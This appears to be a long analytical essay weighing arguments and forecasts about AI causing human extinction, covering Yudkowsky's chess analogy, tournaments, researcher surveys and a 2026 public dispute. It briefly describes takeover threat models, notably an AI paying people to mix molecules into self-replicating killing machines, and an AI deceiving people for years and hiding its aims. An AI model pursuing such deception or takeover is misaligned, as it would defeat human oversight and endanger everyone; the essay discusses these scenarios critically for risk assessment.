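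Checkpoints are more useful for testing predictions than for reassurance. If extinction by an AI's own choice requires self-sufficient industry, anyone who predicts it by 2036 should also expect that industry to begin appearing several years earlier.

### Predicting that a chess master will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known answer to the demand for a mechanism is an analogy with chess. A beginner can be almost certain of losing to a master without knowing which moves the master will play. If the beginner could predict those moves, he would be as good as the master. Yudkowsky argues that people can similarly know that a hostile superintelligence would defeat them without knowing how.

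He is right about chess, but the beginner's confidence comes from evidence. Chess organizations rate players by their past results. If *d* is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected share of the points is:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess master rated 2,400 would take about 99.97% of the points against a beginner rated 1,000. The beginner can predict the loss without knowing which moves the master will play, because many thousands of earlier games have shown how much such a difference in skill matters. There is no such record of people and superintelligent AI competing for control of the world.

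Chess also has fixed rules that both players know, and the beginner knows that the master wants to win. Whether an AI would want to defeat people is one of the main things in dispute, so the analogy can't help settle it.

The players also start with the same pieces. An ordinary club player could beat the world champion if the champion started without a queen or rooks. People now own the factories, armies and power stations, so an AI would start with far fewer resources unless people gave it more. In some games, extra skill soon stops helping. No superintelligence could beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw.

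Yudkowsky could reply that the real world allows far more moves than any board game, so a cleverer player has more ways to surprise an opponent. That is a good reply, since people hunt animals that have no idea how a rifle works. But the real world also has delays and obstacles that chess doesn't, and a professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* objects that such arguments confuse intelligence with power.

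The same professor complains of a catch-22, in which nobody can examine the danger because only a superintelligence could understand it. He compares this to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The appeal to methods beyond human imagination also applies equally to defence, because a friendly superintelligence might find such methods to protect people.

The chess analogy shows that an argument can succeed without naming the winning moves. But such an argument still needs good evidence that the AI would be far more capable at whatever decides the contest, that it would want to win, and that it would start with enough resources.

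### A lower bound on what AI could do

Yudkowsky has also named a mechanism. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagined an AI that persuades or pays people to order and mix biological molecules without knowing their purpose. The molecules would form tiny machines that build better ones, which would copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at about the same time. This would avoid the main weakness of a pandemic or nuclear war, which is that the AI would still have to find isolated survivors.

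He calls this scenario a "lower bound". He doesn't predict that an AI would use this method, only that it would find one at least as good. In terms of probability:

P(some method works) ≥ P(the named method works)

The inequality is true, but it gives a useful lower bound only if the named method has a good chance of working. If someone thinks the tiny machines have a 1% chance, the inequality shows that the total probability is at least 1%, which isn't enough to establish that it is 90%.

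Part of the scenario is already routine. The professor in CNA says Stanford researchers sent genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory and received viruses back in test tubes. But nobody has built anything like Yudkowsky's machines, and Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether anyone could soon. The "lower bound" is therefore speculative too, and it depends on an AI being able to do the science with very few experiments.

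David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes arguments for AI power-seeking, describes a wider pattern he calls a "regression to the inscrutable". After scientists measured the risks from asteroids and volcanoes and found them small, writers on existential risk put more weight on engineered pandemics and AI, which are much harder to examine. Thorstad's complaint is a good reason to distrust high estimates that nobody can check, but it isn't evidence that the risks are small, because a new technology could be both dangerous and hard to study.

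Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction by AI might be invisible to science, but they also offer a way to make progress. They imagine Alice aiming a rocket at the Moon, and Bob objecting that it will miss because the Moon moves. A crude model of the flight could be enough to test Bob's objection, as long as the Moon moves in it. They add that researchers might split the question of AI risk into smaller problems and study each with a manageable model. METR already does something like this when it studies whether AI agents could start a hidden deployment inside a company. Such studies can show that a particular step is harder or easier than people thought, but they can't establish the chance of extinction.

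### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the demand. They argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive AI should have to explain how, and they offer four possible stories:

- **Technical plateau**: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau**: people ban the research that would make it so.
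- **Alignment**: powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight**: people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They see serious difficulties with all four. AI keeps improving, and AI systems may soon help improve it further. Countries and companies have strong reasons to break a ban. AI and people may compete for resources. Oversight relies on people and switches that can fail, so small chances of failure add up over a long period. Even if safety usually kept ahead of danger, humanity would have to survive every period when safety fell behind.

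The paper treats the stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working after the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If each layer has a 90% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is one in 10,000. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is therefore 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and his co-authors describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the two chances of survival differ only about threefold. They think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

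Their reversal is useful for exposing optimists who have never thought about why AI would stay safe. But much of the disagreement about mechanisms is hidden in the first layer, because they define "extremely powerful" AI as capable of threatening humanity's survival and deliberately leave aside how it would do so. Someone who doubts that any AI could reach every island, or run an industry without people, therefore has to classify those doubts under "technical plateau". Evidence that AI is getting better at programming does little to answer them.

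They also estimate something much broader than near-term extinction. They cover a few thousand years, and their "doom" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. AI is much more likely to stay below the necessary level for ten years than for three thousand. If we raise only the first layer's chance of working from 50% to 90%, the 6.25% estimate falls to 1.25%.

### Counting steps and counting routes

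The arithmetic is the same for the survival stories as for a chain of four requirements, such as RAND's. If an AI needs four things to cause extinction, and each independently has a 50% chance of being present, the chance that all four are present is again about 6%.

The requirements may not be independent, though. An AI that was able to deceive people for years would probably also be better at gaining control of machines and at hiding its aims. If the first requirement has a 50% chance, and meeting it makes each of the other three 80% likely, the result is four times as high:

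0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

There may also be several routes to extinction. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If all three depend on the same breakthrough, they may succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 5%.

All these inputs are invented, and anyone can change the answer by dividing the problem more or less finely. Ten steps that each sound likely, at 80%, multiply to about 11%. A sceptic can lower the estimate by adding steps, and a pessimist can raise it by adding routes. The calculation is most useful for finding which number two people disagree about and whether they have counted the same danger twice.

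### Where the numbers come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. They first published *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 because they believed the estimates had become no more rigorous. They consider three sources of a probability. The first is past cases, which insurers use to estimate the risk of accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is theory, such as the physical laws astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they say people mistake for measurement once it is expressed as a percentage.

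Forecasters can sometimes prove that their judgement is good, but not for an event this rare. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance in every decade. By the usual statistical standard, it would take 29 decades without an extinction to show that this was too high:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI. They want policymakers to understand that estimates of the probability of extinction don't come from a tested method. That is sound advice, but policymakers still have to judge how large the risk is, even if they don't put a number on it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were very small, and it should have to defend that view too.

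### What forecasters and researchers say

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is especially useful because it separated catastrophe from extinction. Its participants gave these median chances for 2100:

| Cause and group | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
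| AI, superforecasters | 2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% | 2% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any single person's view. But it suggests that experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe than about how likely such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Both groups also thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone, perhaps because an AI might pursue the survivors.

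The superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked their shorter-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt their low estimates of extinction risk. But the people who did best on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

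In a second project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics apparently thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected change to come more slowly and extinction to be much harder to cause.

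Surveys of AI researchers usually combine extinction with disempowerment. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. Some respondents were instead asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The 5-point gap, which is as large as the first estimate, came from either chance differences between the two groups or the wording of the question.

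A survey from December 2024 also found wide disagreement. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above. He writes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there isn't one on this subject. Researchers who publish on AI are experts in building it, which doesn't necessarily make them good judges of epidemics, famines or industrial supply chains.

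*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project meant to make such forecasts easier to check. In it, AI systems forecast disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Researchers can check the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. But success at predicting a thousand deaths would be weak evidence about extinction, just as the sizes of past wars are weak evidence about a war that kills everyone. The AI systems may also have learned their forecasts from human ones already online.

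### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 these estimates reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him, writing that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

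Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's official one, and that he considered the risk from present models low. His figure therefore depends on his expectations about future AI. The risk for the decade is the chance that developers build an AI able to kill everyone, multiplied by the chance that it then does so. If the first chance is 50%, the second must be above 20% for the risk to exceed 10%, as he estimated. He did not publish either probability with the post, so critics couldn't tell which one they disputed.

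Many critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public would take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed such an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields they expect the disaster to come from. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but still found his account plausible and disturbing.

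Others suspected that the warnings were a marketing trick. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but rejects that suspicion, because warnings that lead politicians to call for pauses could cost the companies a lot of money. This seems right, but sincerity is not evidence of accuracy, so an estimate still needs reasons that other people can examine.

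### How far definitions explain the differences

Newspapers put Hubinger's figure beside estimates of different events. Dario Amodei's 25% is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include a lasting dictatorship. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that researchers also fear futures in which people survive.

| Who | What would have to happen | By when | Chance |
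|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Tournament experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
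| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

In the tournament, asking about extinction instead of catastrophe cut the estimates by a factor of four or five. Changing the deadline can matter even more, as it did with the thousand-year question. Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates, all made at the same time, ranged from 20% to 46% depending on the bad outcome.

Some estimates are also conditional. Christiano wrote in September that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Someone who fully agrees could still give a low overall chance of disaster if they expect governments to act first. One reader of Hanania's article makes this point about optimistic forecasts in general, and adds that citing them as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

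Definitions can't explain the whole difference, however. Even if the tournament's experts had placed all of their 3% before 2036, Hubinger's figure would still be more than three times as high. His figure is also more than twice the AI forecasters' figure for a disaster that would kill about an eighth as many people and could happen any time until 2050.

The blogger Goedecke dismisses the objection that a few people would survive in the Amazon or in ruined cities, and thinks anyone who relies on it has almost conceded the argument. He is right when the question is whether a government should prevent such a disaster, since 8 billion deaths would be reason enough. But a forecaster who predicts extinction has to account for those survivors, and Hubinger's critics were asking about the death of every human being.
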